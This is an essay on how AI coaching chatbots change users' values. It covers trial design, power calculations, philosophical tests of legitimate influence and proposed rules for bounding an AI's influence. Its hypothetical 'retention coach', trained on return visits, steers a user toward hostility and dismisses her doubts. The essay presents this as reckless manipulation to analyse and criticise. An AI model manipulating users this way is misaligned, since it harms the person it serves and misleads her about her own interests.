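Suppose the logs show that 60% of people who ask a chatbot how to confront a colleague go on to do it within a week. That figure alone can't show whether the advice had any effect, because the logs don't record how many would have done it anyway. If 50% would have, the advice raised the share by ten percentage points. If 60% would have, it didn't change the share. If 70% would have, using the chatbot put some people off, perhaps because they had already let out their frustration.

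Comparing each user's behaviour before and after the conversation does not solve this, because people tend to ask for advice when they are already about to act. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Ai, 2026) describes the same problem with web searches. Someone planning a trip may ask a chatbot a question in the middle of a burst of searching, and a simple analysis would attribute the later searches to the chatbot's answer. Maya is most likely to ask about Daniel on the night she has had enough, and she might have spoken to him the next morning anyway.

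Comparing heavy users with light ones can also be misleading. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on participants' wellbeing or behaviour. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

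A company could learn more from its logs by switching a coaching feature on for a random half of the users who agreed to take part. The two halves would then be comparable, but the logs would still cover only what people typed to the chatbot, not what they said to each other.

Satisfaction scores can mislead whether they are collected early or late. Early ratings would have favoured Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots, which lost most of their lead within a month. Late ratings come only from people who still use the product, so they could miss many of the people it helped. In Wan and Hwang's interviews, people who had been helped tended to use AI less.

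Users' standards may change during coaching. If months of advice left a user caring less about her colleagues' comfort, she would judge the results by her new values and might give the coach the highest rating. A satisfaction score would not show whether she had got what she originally wanted or had come to want something else.

### A trial that could detect a changed habit

Suppose researchers recruit people who, like Maya, want to change how they deal with others, and give a randomly chosen half of them an AI coach for three months.

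Participants should write down what they want to change, with whom, and what they do not want to lose before they learn which group they are in. Maya might write that she wants to tell colleagues when their lateness costs her time, without shouting at them. Judges can then score her later conversations against her own goal. This stops the researchers from counting every change as a success, including one the coach talked her into. It also keeps opposite changes in timid and blunt people from cancelling out. A 28-day trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) similarly recorded at the start whether people preferred an AI or a human partner in various situations.

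The other half should work through the same topics in a workbook, on the same schedule, without an AI coach. Without this group, the researchers could credit the AI with changes that came from motivation, the passing of time or thinking about the problem. A third group with neither the coach nor the workbook would show whether the workbook had any effect.

Keeping people away from AI is difficult but possible. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers offered regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to give up AI, then assigned some to abstain for two weeks and others for one day. Because everyone had agreed to abstain before being assigned, the two groups were less likely to drop out at different rates. As the title indicates, the longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction.

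That result does not settle whether coaching is harmful, because participants gave up all use of AI and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. In a coaching trial, it would be better to ask the workbook group to avoid AI only for personal matters. Anyone who broke this rule should still be analysed in their assigned group. Rule-breaking would make the two groups' use of AI more similar, which would usually make the coach's effect look smaller than it was.

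After three months, the researchers should withdraw the coach, wait two weeks and then have every participant discuss an unfamiliar conflict with an actor. This prevents the researchers from mistaking the AI's words for the user's own, or a recently memorised phrase for a skill. The people judging the conversations should not know who had been coached.

However, people who know they are being tested will try hard, so the conversation would measure skill rather than habit. To measure habit, the researchers could also message participants at random times over several weeks to ask whether anyone had just made an unreasonable request of them and, if so, how they had replied. Some messages would reach Maya on evenings when she was too tired to make an effort.

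Trials of AI coaching should have friends, partners or colleagues rate each person at the start and again later, because coaching can change how people see themselves more than how they behave. The closest existing model, *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021), collected such ratings. Its 1,523 participants chose a trait to change, and an app with a chatbot coached them for three months. People who received the coaching reported more change than those on a waiting list. Those who wanted more of a trait, such as extraversion, reported a moderate increase from their starting level (*d* = 0.52), and people who knew them noticed a smaller one (*d* = 0.35). Those who wanted less of a trait reported a decrease of similar size (*d* = −0.58), but the decrease others saw (*d* = −0.22) could have been due to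 chance.

These changes were still present three months after the coaching ended, which is much longer than most AI studies last. But people on the waiting list received the coaching after one month, so the later results had no randomly assigned comparison group. Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2024), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, examined the three most popular goals and found that observers reported only small changes that were not statistically significant. People who wanted to become more extraverted mainly reported being more sociable, rather than changing in every aspect of extraversion.

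Observers who know what someone is working on may see the change they expect, so the researchers should ask about several traits without revealing which one the participant is trying to change. Observers can also report drawbacks that a participant might miss. For example, Daniel may think Maya has become rude when she feels she has become direct.

To detect homogenisation, the researchers should compare every pair of people within each group, not only nearest matches as in the Lend an Ear trial. Without a measure of variety, a better average could hide that everyone had learned to handle conflict in the same way. If timid and blunt people both wrote that their goal was to be moderately direct, some convergence is what they asked for. Convergence in things nobody set out to change, such as humour or formality, would be more worrying.

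The researchers should repeat these measurements six and twelve months after withdrawing the coach. Otherwise, they could mistake a temporary improvement for a habit, or miss a harm that takes time to appear.

### How many people it would need

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose researchers want to detect *d* = 0.2, about the size of the difference in social satisfaction in the three-week trial of affirming advice. They use the usual 5% significance threshold and want 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is that large.

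If each group has *n* people, the difference between the groups' averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. To count as significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true effect has to be a further 1.28 standard errors beyond that point, so that 90% of trials would clear it. This gives:

0.2 = (1.96 + 1.28) × √(2/n)

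n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 525

The trial therefore needs about 525 people in each group, or 1,050 in total. A third group, such as one that did nothing, would need another 525. Detecting an effect half as large (*d* = 0.1) would take about 2,100 people in each group.

The calculation assumes one main outcome, which the researchers must choose in advance. Testing more outcomes creates more chances for a false positive, and correcting for that requires more people. Akbulut and colleagues included a correction for multiple tests and aimed for 380 people per group to detect *d* = 0.3, whereas the formula above gives about 233. Their final groups averaged about 330 people.

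A trial with 525 people in each group could reliably detect only a fairly large loss of variety in directness. If directness scores follow a bell curve, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting a fall of about 13% in their standard deviation.

The trial needs 525 people per group to finish, so the researchers have to recruit more. Kirk and colleagues paid a bonus for each completed week, and 91% of the people who began the conversations stayed for all four weeks. With the same retention, 577 recruits per group would be enough. Longer studies usually retain a smaller share of participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart, and only 439 of 1,182 (37.1%) returned. At that rate, the coaching trial would need to recruit about 1,415 people per group.

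Recruiting more people would make up for the number who drop out but would not remove the bias that dropouts can cause. Only 36.2% of the participants in Stieger and colleagues' trial completed the survey at three months, and Olaru and colleagues found that those who completed it were more conscientious than those who left. In a coaching trial, people disappointed with the coach might leave while similar people given the workbook stayed, which would make the coach look better than it was. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that even over three weeks, 15.7% of people assigned to an AI missed at least one session, while 10% of those not assigned to an AI did not complete both of their surveys. The researchers should therefore keep paying people to complete the later measurements even if they stop using the coach.

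## Philosophical tests of legitimate influence on character

Even a good trial that found coaching had changed Maya's values could not show whether the change was good for her. Suppose she used to care a lot about keeping the peace and only a little about fair treatment, and coaching has reversed this. The same facts can then support the judgment that she has become rather selfish, if we use her old values, or that she has stopped letting people take advantage of her, if we use her new ones.

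Maya could use either of two hypothetical coaches. The practice coach role-plays as Daniel, tells Maya when she has apologised for something that wasn't her fault, and suggests that she stop using it once she can manage alone. The retention coach starts the same way, but its maker trains it to maximise return visits, and people who have just had a row come back more often than people who have settled one. Over six months its advice gets harsher, although nobody at the company planned this. By the end, Maya says the coaching is the best thing she has ever done. She also interrupts colleagues, copies managers into complaints about small delays, and thinks people who smooth things over are weak.

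Most people would feel that the retention coach has wronged her, but it is hard to say what her complaint would be, since she asked to change and is happy with the result.

### Choosing for a future self

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this kind of problem famous with a story about vampires. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019), Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have already accepted tell you they love it, and that you would have to become a vampire yourself to understand why. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which you could not have learned in any other way, and also changes what you care about. The main real-life example is having a child. You cannot choose by imagining your future life, because you don't know what that life will be like or what you will be like when you live it.

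Maya's case probably falls short of this definition. She has watched direct people all her life and can imagine being one, and she could presumably change back. But the difficulty about values remains even when someone can predict the future perfectly well, as several cases in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2017) show. In one, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. She also knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and that as an officer she would come to value conformity more and be slightly more content than in conservation. Even knowing all this, she doesn't know which set of values to choose by.

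Coaching also differs from Dracula's offer because it works gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people gradually too. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee or dinner with them transforms nobody, but after some decades together the couple may want quite different things from life than they did when they met. Maya may likewise never have had a single moment when she could weigh up the whole change.

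### Consent beforehand

The most obvious test is whether Maya agreed to the change before it began. This test leaves her in charge of her own life and explains why the case for a coach is stronger when she seeks it out. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, who argues for a "moral duty not to interfere with the autonomous self-making of others" when they choose a transformative experience to find out who they will become. On this view, a friend who preferred the accommodating Maya would need a good reason to stop her. Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, accept that this view contains an important truth but argue that Akhlaghi's new moral apparatus obscures it.

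Maya's consent was too vague, because she asked only to become "more direct", which could describe either coach's results. Asking her permission more often would not necessarily help. Each of the retention coach's suggestions might be only slightly sharper than the last, so she could agree to every one and still end up behaving in a way she would have refused at the start.

Better consent would cover the effects of coaching as well as the advice. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest that a system able to predict how an item would change someone's preferences should ask before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which lets viewers avoid scenes that might upset them. No company can currently predict how three months of coaching would change Maya's values, so none could warn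 her accurately. A company could, however, have her write down her goals and limits, as in the proposed trial, and check her progress against them every few weeks.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, recommended keeping big decisions reversible. For example, a couple might live together before marrying. Maya could try being direct with Daniel for a fortnight before doing the same with her family.

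Legitimate influence doesn't always require consent, though. If a friend tells Maya, unasked, that she lets people take advantage of her, the remark may change Maya's life, and she would have no grounds for complaint. Consent matters more when the influence is sustained and comes from someone with interests of their own.

### Approval afterwards

We could also wait and ask Maya whether she is glad. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented, without removing any options. Listing healthy dishes first on a menu is a nudge. A nudge passes if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves".

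This test has much in its favour. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that it can respect people's own judgment and promote their welfare, if they are best placed to know whether a choice has improved their lives. After coaching, Maya knows what it is like to tell Daniel that his work is late, which she could only guess at before. The test is also stricter than a satisfaction survey. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets it to mean that we have to imagine what she would say with plenty of time, all the relevant evidence and no biases.

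Successful indoctrination would still pass this test. A recruit whom a cult has convinced to value obedience above everything else will usually be grateful, and more time and evidence might not change what they value. Paul raises the same doubt about the vampires, whose enthusiasm might only show that Dracula's bite has twisted their desires.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates cases where this problem arises from those where it does not. When a nudge helps people get what they already clearly want or overcome a lack of self-control, their later approval is good evidence. In other cases, the nudge itself produces the preference by which people judge it. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein concedes that such people may be grateful "even if they did not want to be nudged in advance".

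The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticised the same reasoning when people apply it to themselves. "I'll be glad I did it" is a fair reason to go for a run on a cold night, but Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's examples to show where it goes wrong. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about 40. The danger will pass if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will be glad she did, because she will love her child and would not swap it for another, but that is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

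Approval also does not always favour one option. Paul and Sunstein argue that when a choice is transformative, people might be happy whichever option they choose. Maya could be pleased with the practice coach if she used it, and equally with the retention coach if she used that instead, so her approval would give no reason to prefer either.

The test can also be too harsh. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, wants to write a novel that would meet her current literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would then think the book wasn't good enough. Similarly, a coach that taught Maya to value frankness could leave her embarrassed by the timid first message it had helped her write, and her embarrassment would be a sign that the coaching had worked.

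### Asking at both times

It seems natural to accept only changes that Maya would welcome both before and after they happen. This rules out the cult, assuming the recruit did not want to become obedient. Pettigrew shows that this test still allows some bad influences, using two versions of a person deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers measure how much the person values each life.

| Case and time | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
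|---|---:|---:|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

A person who stays child-free keeps the values they had before. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a government that nudged them to adopt would pass the double test. But adoption takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. It would be better to stay child-free with a slight regret.

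Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times and to average their values. The person decides how much weight each self gets. If the present self gets three-quarters and the future self one-quarter, the values before the decision are:

Happy Parent: parenthood = ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, child-free life = 12

Unhappy Parent: parenthood = ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, child-free life = 120

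On this proposal, a nudge is legitimate if the averaged values favour it both before and after. The nudge now fails for the unhappy parent, as it should. But it passes for the happy parent, who did not want a child until the government changed that. This is the case that made the original test look wrong.

Even a very small weight for the future self will justify an influence that makes people enthusiastic enough about their new lives. If *w* is that weight, parenthood is worth 8 + 120*w* to the happy parent, which exceeds 12 when *w* is more than one-thirtieth. A coach that made Maya passionate about confrontation would therefore be easier to defend than one that left her mildly in favour of it, which seems the wrong way round.

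Pettigrew allows some protection. People may give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and less weight to one they hardly recognise. If they have not chosen weights, anyone who wants to influence them needs strong evidence of what they would choose. Maya has almost certainly never thought about these weights, and a company would struggle to find out what she would choose. According to the encyclopedia, Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people and relies on comparing how strongly two very different selves value things. It is far from obvious that the parent's 128 and the child-free person's 12 are on the same scale.

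Pettigrew's discussion of undecided weights may be more useful for coaching. Suppose someone has set no weights but would have set them against the change if asked. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for a government to nudge that person anyway, mainly because an institution with so much power over people's lives should not shape what they want. A coaching company has less power than a government, since Maya can cancel her subscription. But it may still influence millions of people at once, and it has more to gain than a friend does from what they come to value.

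### What Maya wants to want

People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone might enjoy a film and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call such preferences meta-preferences and argue that any account of when it is acceptable to change preferences must include them. They add that people care about how a change happens as well as where it leads. Maya wishes that other people's annoyance bothered her less, and she would rather achieve that by practising than by being provoked.

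Meta-preferences explain why changing a person's values is sometimes a service to them, which neither of Maya's two sets of values can explain alone. Causal analysis can establish that a coach made Maya care less about annoying people, but knowing whether she welcomed the change requires knowing what she wanted to become. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

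However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong preference. After reading an article about boundaries, Maya might vaguely wish she cared less about her mother's opinion, though their closeness is one of the best things in her life. A coach that acted on that wish would not be helping her. The coach may also not need to change what she wants. Ashton and Franklin mention an introverted professor who acts like an extravert in lectures in order to teach well. Similarly, Maya could be direct at the office to protect her evenings and still hate making a fuss.

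A more serious problem is that coaching can also change the meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. If the retention coach taught Maya to admire people who never back down, she would want to want confrontation, and the coach would pass the test. Appealing to her preferences about her meta-preferences would not solve the problem, because coaching could change those too.

The designers could hold the coach to the wishes that Maya recorded at the start, but then it couldn't help her see that those wishes were misguided, as a good coach might. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a person's initial state is the baseline, any significant change counts as harm, even though people change all the time and often for the better. The alternative is to estimate how the person would have changed without the system, which for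 Maya would require something like the trial's control group.

It may be better for a coach to remind Maya of her original wishes than to treat them as a limit. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should tell users what it has inferred about them, for example that they like 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. A coach could remind Maya that she started out wanting to be firm without shouting, point out that she has described four shouting matches this month, and ask whether her aim has changed.

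### How the values came about

Two people can want the same thing but differ in how they came to want it. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with Aesop's fox, which cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference has adapted to its poor options without the fox noticing. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately try to change what they want.

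The fable casts doubt on Maya's old values as well as her new ones. She may sincerely not mind finishing Daniel's half of the report because, in her experience, complaining has never achieved anything. If so, it would be odd to treat her resignation as the standard a coach must respect. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any reluctance, by telling users that they only think they are content. The fair test is to improve Maya's options. If she can easily refuse and still helps Daniel, she is probably just generous.

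John Christman, a philosopher who writes about autonomy, proposed a test based on how a preference developed. Roughly, Maya's new values are her own if she would not have resisted their development had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. This test can identify some indoctrination that would be missed by asking only whether she approves of her values afterwards. Maya may love being confrontational and still be appalled to learn that the program became harsher because her quarrels kept bringing her back to it.

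But she may not be. Pettigrew makes this objection to a similar view Gerald Dworkin defended, that people are autonomous if they endorse both their aims and how those aims were formed. Someone nudged into becoming a parent could endorse both the nudge and being a parent. Maya could say she doesn't care why the coach toughened her up, because she is glad it did.

Christman's proviso about reflection is meant for such cases, but someone then has to judge whether Maya's reflection is sound. Her reflection cannot be free of outside influence, since family, friends and the media shape the values anyone starts from. A more practical standard would be to check for things that make it harder to think, such as exhaustion, isolation, pressure or missing information. Maya could consider the question some weeks after she last used the coach, with its records in front of her and with a friend who is willing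 to disagree.

Acquiring a good trait in a bad way is also not a reason to give it up. A man who learned punctuality from a bullying father can resent the bullying and stay punctual. Similarly, Maya might have a justified complaint about how a coach influenced her and still want to keep some of what it taught her.

### How the influence works

The remaining tests concern the method itself. One is whether the influence works by giving reasons. Franklin and colleagues cite Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative when it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. If the coach tells Maya that Daniel may not know how long the work takes her, she can judge whether that is true, which gives her some protection against bad advice.

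But much good coaching contains no argument. Repeating a sentence until your voice stops shaking calms your nerves, and the confetti in Noora was a reward. The natural reply is that Maya has a reason to choose this kind of practice and understands what it is for, even if the exercise contains no argument.

Influence through reasons can also go wrong. The retention coach might give Maya true reasons for standing firm but leave out every reason for patience. The philosopher Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence helps explain what is wrong here. On this account, manipulators choose whatever moves people, without regard for whether it shows them what they have reason to do. A coach that favours the arguments that bring Maya back fits this description, even if every argument is sound.

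Another test is whether the influence is open. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider hiddenness essential because it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, in which people generally know what someone is doing to them. If Maya doesn't know that the coach is stirring up her quarrels, she can't agree to it or guard against it.

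Claire Benn and Seth Lazar deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin agree, arguing that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. For example, Maya's mother might sigh and say she will manage on her own at Christmas, and Maya may cancel her holiday even though she sees that her mother is using guilt. Those who think manipulation must be hidden could call this pressure instead, in which case the dispute is partly about what "manipulation" means.

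In practice, the dispute is about whether disclosure is enough. If manipulation must be hidden, the company could end it by telling Maya, clearly and at the right moment, what it has trained the coach to do. If manipulation can be open, she could understand the notice and still be manipulated. Benn and Lazar's view seems the better guide to coaching, because knowing that a program's training gives it a stake in your quarrels does not tell you which of your grievances it has exaggerated.

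Openness is hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that users may misunderstand how a system works, that its designers may not fully understand it either, and that asking people whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes.

The retention coach also raises the question of whether manipulation can be unintended. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if that behaviour earns a higher reward in training. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since training may never expose the system to that higher reward. The risk grows when training rewards results over a long period, because addiction develops over many interactions. Some philosophers think manipulation must be intended, while others think it is enough to pursue an aim recklessly. Recklessness is surely enough for Maya's complaint. The company chose to reward return visits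 and did not check what was causing them.

The last question about method is whether Maya could resist. She can ignore any piece of advice, which makes coaching milder than a threat. But resistance depends partly on having a settled view. Pettigrew describes experiments in which people with no strong initial preference tended to choose whichever option they encountered first. People who seek coaching because they are unsure how to behave may be in a similar position.

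Schubert (2015) argues that nudges threaten people's ability to create themselves over time more than they threaten autonomy. That worry applies even to a coach that is always right and easy to refuse. If the coach gave Maya a view of every disagreement before she had formed her own, she would get little practice at deciding what kind of colleague she wanted to be.

### Seeking a value you do not yet understand

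Several of these tests assume that Maya knows what she is aiming for. Often people don't, which is why they want a teacher. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the process of acquiring a new value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who hopes to become a wine connoisseur but cannot yet taste what connoisseurs taste. Such people act for what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional and directed at something they grasp only dimly and indirectly. This can be perfectly rational, even though they could not say exactly what they hope to gain.

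Maya's wish fits this description well. At first, she may think directness means being allowed to say unpleasant things. With practice, she might discover that it can be a way of trusting people, such as trusting Daniel to cope with a complaint. She could not have agreed to that lesson in advance, because she would not have understood it. On Callard's account, a coach can therefore go beyond Maya's original request and still be helping her with her own project.

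It also has an advantage over Paul's suggestion that people can choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Callard objects that this suggestion gives people no way to prefer one discovery to another. Both coaches would show Maya a new side of herself, so curiosity alone would give her no reason to choose the practice coach.

A learner cannot fully check the teacher. If Maya finds the retention coach's advice harsh, the coach can tell her that she is still thinking like a timid person and will understand later. The vampires said much the same thing, but a good teacher sometimes has to say it too. While she is changing, Maya may not be able to tell whether she is gaining insight or being indoctrinated, because both feel like seeing what she used to miss.

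Maya can still make some checks along the way. Just as a wine student can compare notes with tasters who trained elsewhere, she can ask a colleague whose frankness she already admires what they would have said to Daniel. She can also look for small results that make sense by her old standards, such as a report that arrives on time or a disagreement that ends without a grudge. She should be suspicious if every benefit lies in the future and every doubt counts as a symptom of her old self. A coach that discouraged her from asking anyone else would be worse still, because it would remove her best means of checking.

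### The two coaches compared

The table shows how each test applies to both coaches as described at the start, assuming that Maya ends up pleased with whichever coach she used.

| Test | Practice coach | Retention coach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Passes | Fails, since she agreed to directness and got hostility |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| Approval at both times | Passes | Fails by her original values, but could pass if averaged with strong new ones |
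| Meta-preferences | Passes | Fails by those she began with, passes by those she ended with |
| History | Passes | Fails if she would reject the change on learning its cause |
| Reasons | Passes, if she understands the exercises | Doubtful, since true arguments can be one-sided |
| Openness | Passes | Fails |
| Resistibility | Passes | Doubtful, since she had no settled view to defend |

The tests agree about the practice coach but disagree about the retention coach, mostly according to whether they rely on Maya as she is after the change. The test of approval afterwards relies on her completely, so it is the easiest for a company to pass by changing the person who judges. Her approval cannot show that the influence was legitimate, but it is still evidence about her welfare. If she hated the result, that would be a reason to look at the coach more closely.

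The other tests give different results if we change the example. Suppose the company displays a clear notice that it trains the coach to increase return visits and that this may encourage arguments, and Maya keeps using it. The coach now passes the test of openness, and on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition it no longer manipulates her. If she understands the notice and continues, she has at least partly consented. But the coach's advice still depends on what brings her back, so it remains careless in Klenk's sense. Her complaint is weaker than before, but a warning is not enough when the company could easily remove the harm.

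Now suppose the company gives no notice, but return visits happen to peak when users are exactly as firm as Maya hoped to become. She gets the character she asked for through a process she knows nothing about. This passes the tests based on results but fails the test of openness and Klenk's standard of care. It is hard to say that the coach harmed her, because she is no worse off than she would have been with the practice coach. She could still object to the risk, since the coach would have shaped her differently if that had been more profitable. This seems a real but smaller complaint, like that of a patient whose doctor prescribed the right drug because the manufacturer paid for it.

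The practice coach can also produce a result that Maya regrets. She speaks to Daniel calmly, but he takes offence and moves to another team, and she misses him. She now does not approve of the coaching, but she chose the aim, understood the method and could have stopped at any time. She could naturally wish she had never started without thinking the coach had wronged her.

These tests don't cover the effects on Daniel. They establish whether Maya has a complaint about what happened to her character, but he has to live with that character too. If she had asked a coach to help her become ruthless, it could have passed every test, respecting her wishes and explaining its methods, while teaching her to treat him badly.

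## Rules proposed for AI influence on users

A company with millions of users cannot discuss with each of them whether they have a complaint about how they have changed. It needs a rule it can build into a system, and a regulator needs one it can enforce. Two researchers have proposed a numerical limit on how far an AI may shift what a person wants. European Union law bans manipulative techniques that lead to serious harm, and chatbot companies have published standards for how their models should treat people.

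### A budget for changing what someone wants

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so an AI that talks to someone for months is bound to affect what they want. They would allow this but limit it. Under their "bounded influence" rule, a designer predicts a person's preferences with the AI, predicts them again under some baseline, such as doing without it, and caps the difference:

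Δₜ = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t, T | A step in time, such as a week, and the last step that counts |
| θₜ | The person's preferences at step t |
| π, π₀ | The AI's policy (its way of choosing what to do) and the baseline policy |
| E | The average over everything that might happen under a policy |
| d | A measure of the distance between two sets of preferences |
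| Δₜ | The gap between the two predictions at step t |
| B | The budget for all the gaps added together |
| δ_max | The largest gap allowed at any one step |

Suppose Maya's preference for directness starts at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there without the AI. With the AI, it rises to 0.45, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.70 over four weeks. The weekly gaps from 0.40 are 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.30, which add up to 0.67. If the budget is 0.5, the coach is within it after three weeks, when the total is 0.37, but exceeds it in the fourth.

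This total of 0.67 overstates the change in Maya's preference, which has moved by 0.30, because it adds the full gap again each week. If she stopped using the coach after week four and her preference stayed the same, the total would still reach 0.97 in week five and keep rising. Any lasting change would eventually use up any budget, even if it was the change she wanted.

The limit on single steps has a similar problem. Kanwal and Tran intend it to control the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap. If δ_max is 0.15, the coach breaks the limit in week three because the gap has built up to 0.20, even though Maya's preference never moves by more than 0.10 in a week. To control speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows each week.

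### The choice of baseline

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Suppose a good human coach would have brought Maya to 0.45, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.63.

| Week | With the AI | With no coach | Gap | With a human coach | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
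| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.67 | | 0.13 |

Measured against the human coach, the same AI has used only about a quarter of its budget. An AI that left Maya unchanged would now exceed the budget, with a total of 0.54, because the formula counts distance in either direction.

Neither baseline is neutral. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing against no intervention helps limit manipulation but works badly when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. If Maya's patience with Daniel is only resignation, a rule that keeps her near 0.40 preserves that resignation. A human baseline avoids this problem but would excuse an AI for any bad influence that human coaches commonly have.

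A stricter rule, proposed before Kanwal and Tran's paper, sets no budget. It accepts a system only if the system does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences considered. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often result in doing nothing. Maya's coach, for example, would be rejected if even one possible version of Maya preferred things as they were.

Kanwal and Tran's rule is harder to apply than its arithmetic makes it seem. A control group could provide the baseline, but only as an average for people like Maya. When preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in a fixed situation, such as when a colleague misses a deadline, but that comparison would also pick up new skills and beliefs.

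### Why size alone cannot mark harm

The main weakness of any limit based on effect size is that it can block helpful influence while allowing harmful influence. In the Lend an Ear trial, AI coaching raised an empathy score by about 1 SD in a single session. In another experiment, three weeks of affirming AI advice lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives by about 0.2 SD, compared with a neutral AI. A cap of 0.5 SD would have blocked the coaching but not the affirming advice.

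The outcomes, a skill and a feeling about one's social life, are not really comparable, and neither is a preference in Kanwal and Tran's sense. Still, most people would welcome the larger change but not the smaller one.

Adding up the gaps over time might help. If the gain in empathy faded after a week while the loss of satisfaction lasted a year, the weekly gaps would add up to about 1 and 0.2 × 52 = 10.4, and the flattery would look worse. If both lasted a year, the coaching would again look about five times as bad. The studies did not follow people long enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

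Bounded influence, which limits the size of the AI's effect on a person, is one of five constraints Kanwal and Tran place on an AI that is otherwise trying to improve that person's well-being. Another, inner coherence, limits conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. A coach that talked Maya into reporting colleagues she feels loyal to would do badly on this constraint. The rule would have to allow some conflict, though, since even good practice involves some discomfort now for the sake of something she cares about.

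Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back, would not strongly prefer that things had gone differently. On its own, this rule has the same weakness as the test of approval afterwards, because the system may have changed the person who judges it. Bounded influence reduces this problem by limiting how much the system may change that person, which is probably the best argument for limiting the size of the influence.

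Under the epistemic integrity constraint, an AI must not, on average, increase the errors in the factual beliefs behind people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran mention the Brier score as one way to measure error in forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Maya is 90% sure that Daniel will be angry if she complains, but she complains and he isn't. Her error is 0.9² = 0.81. If the coach had first lowered her estimate to 30%, her error would have been 0.3² = 0.09. The constraint doesn't cover moral questions, such as whether Daniel deserves more patience.

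Affirming advice may go wrong by making people's beliefs less accurate. It does this if it leads them to overestimate how hard it will be to make a friend understand them, even if the effect on their satisfaction is small.

The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires a system to keep people's options open when it cannot determine what they want. If the coach cannot tell whether Maya wants to be firm or fierce, it should suggest that she talk to Daniel privately before complaining to their manager, because she can still complain later.

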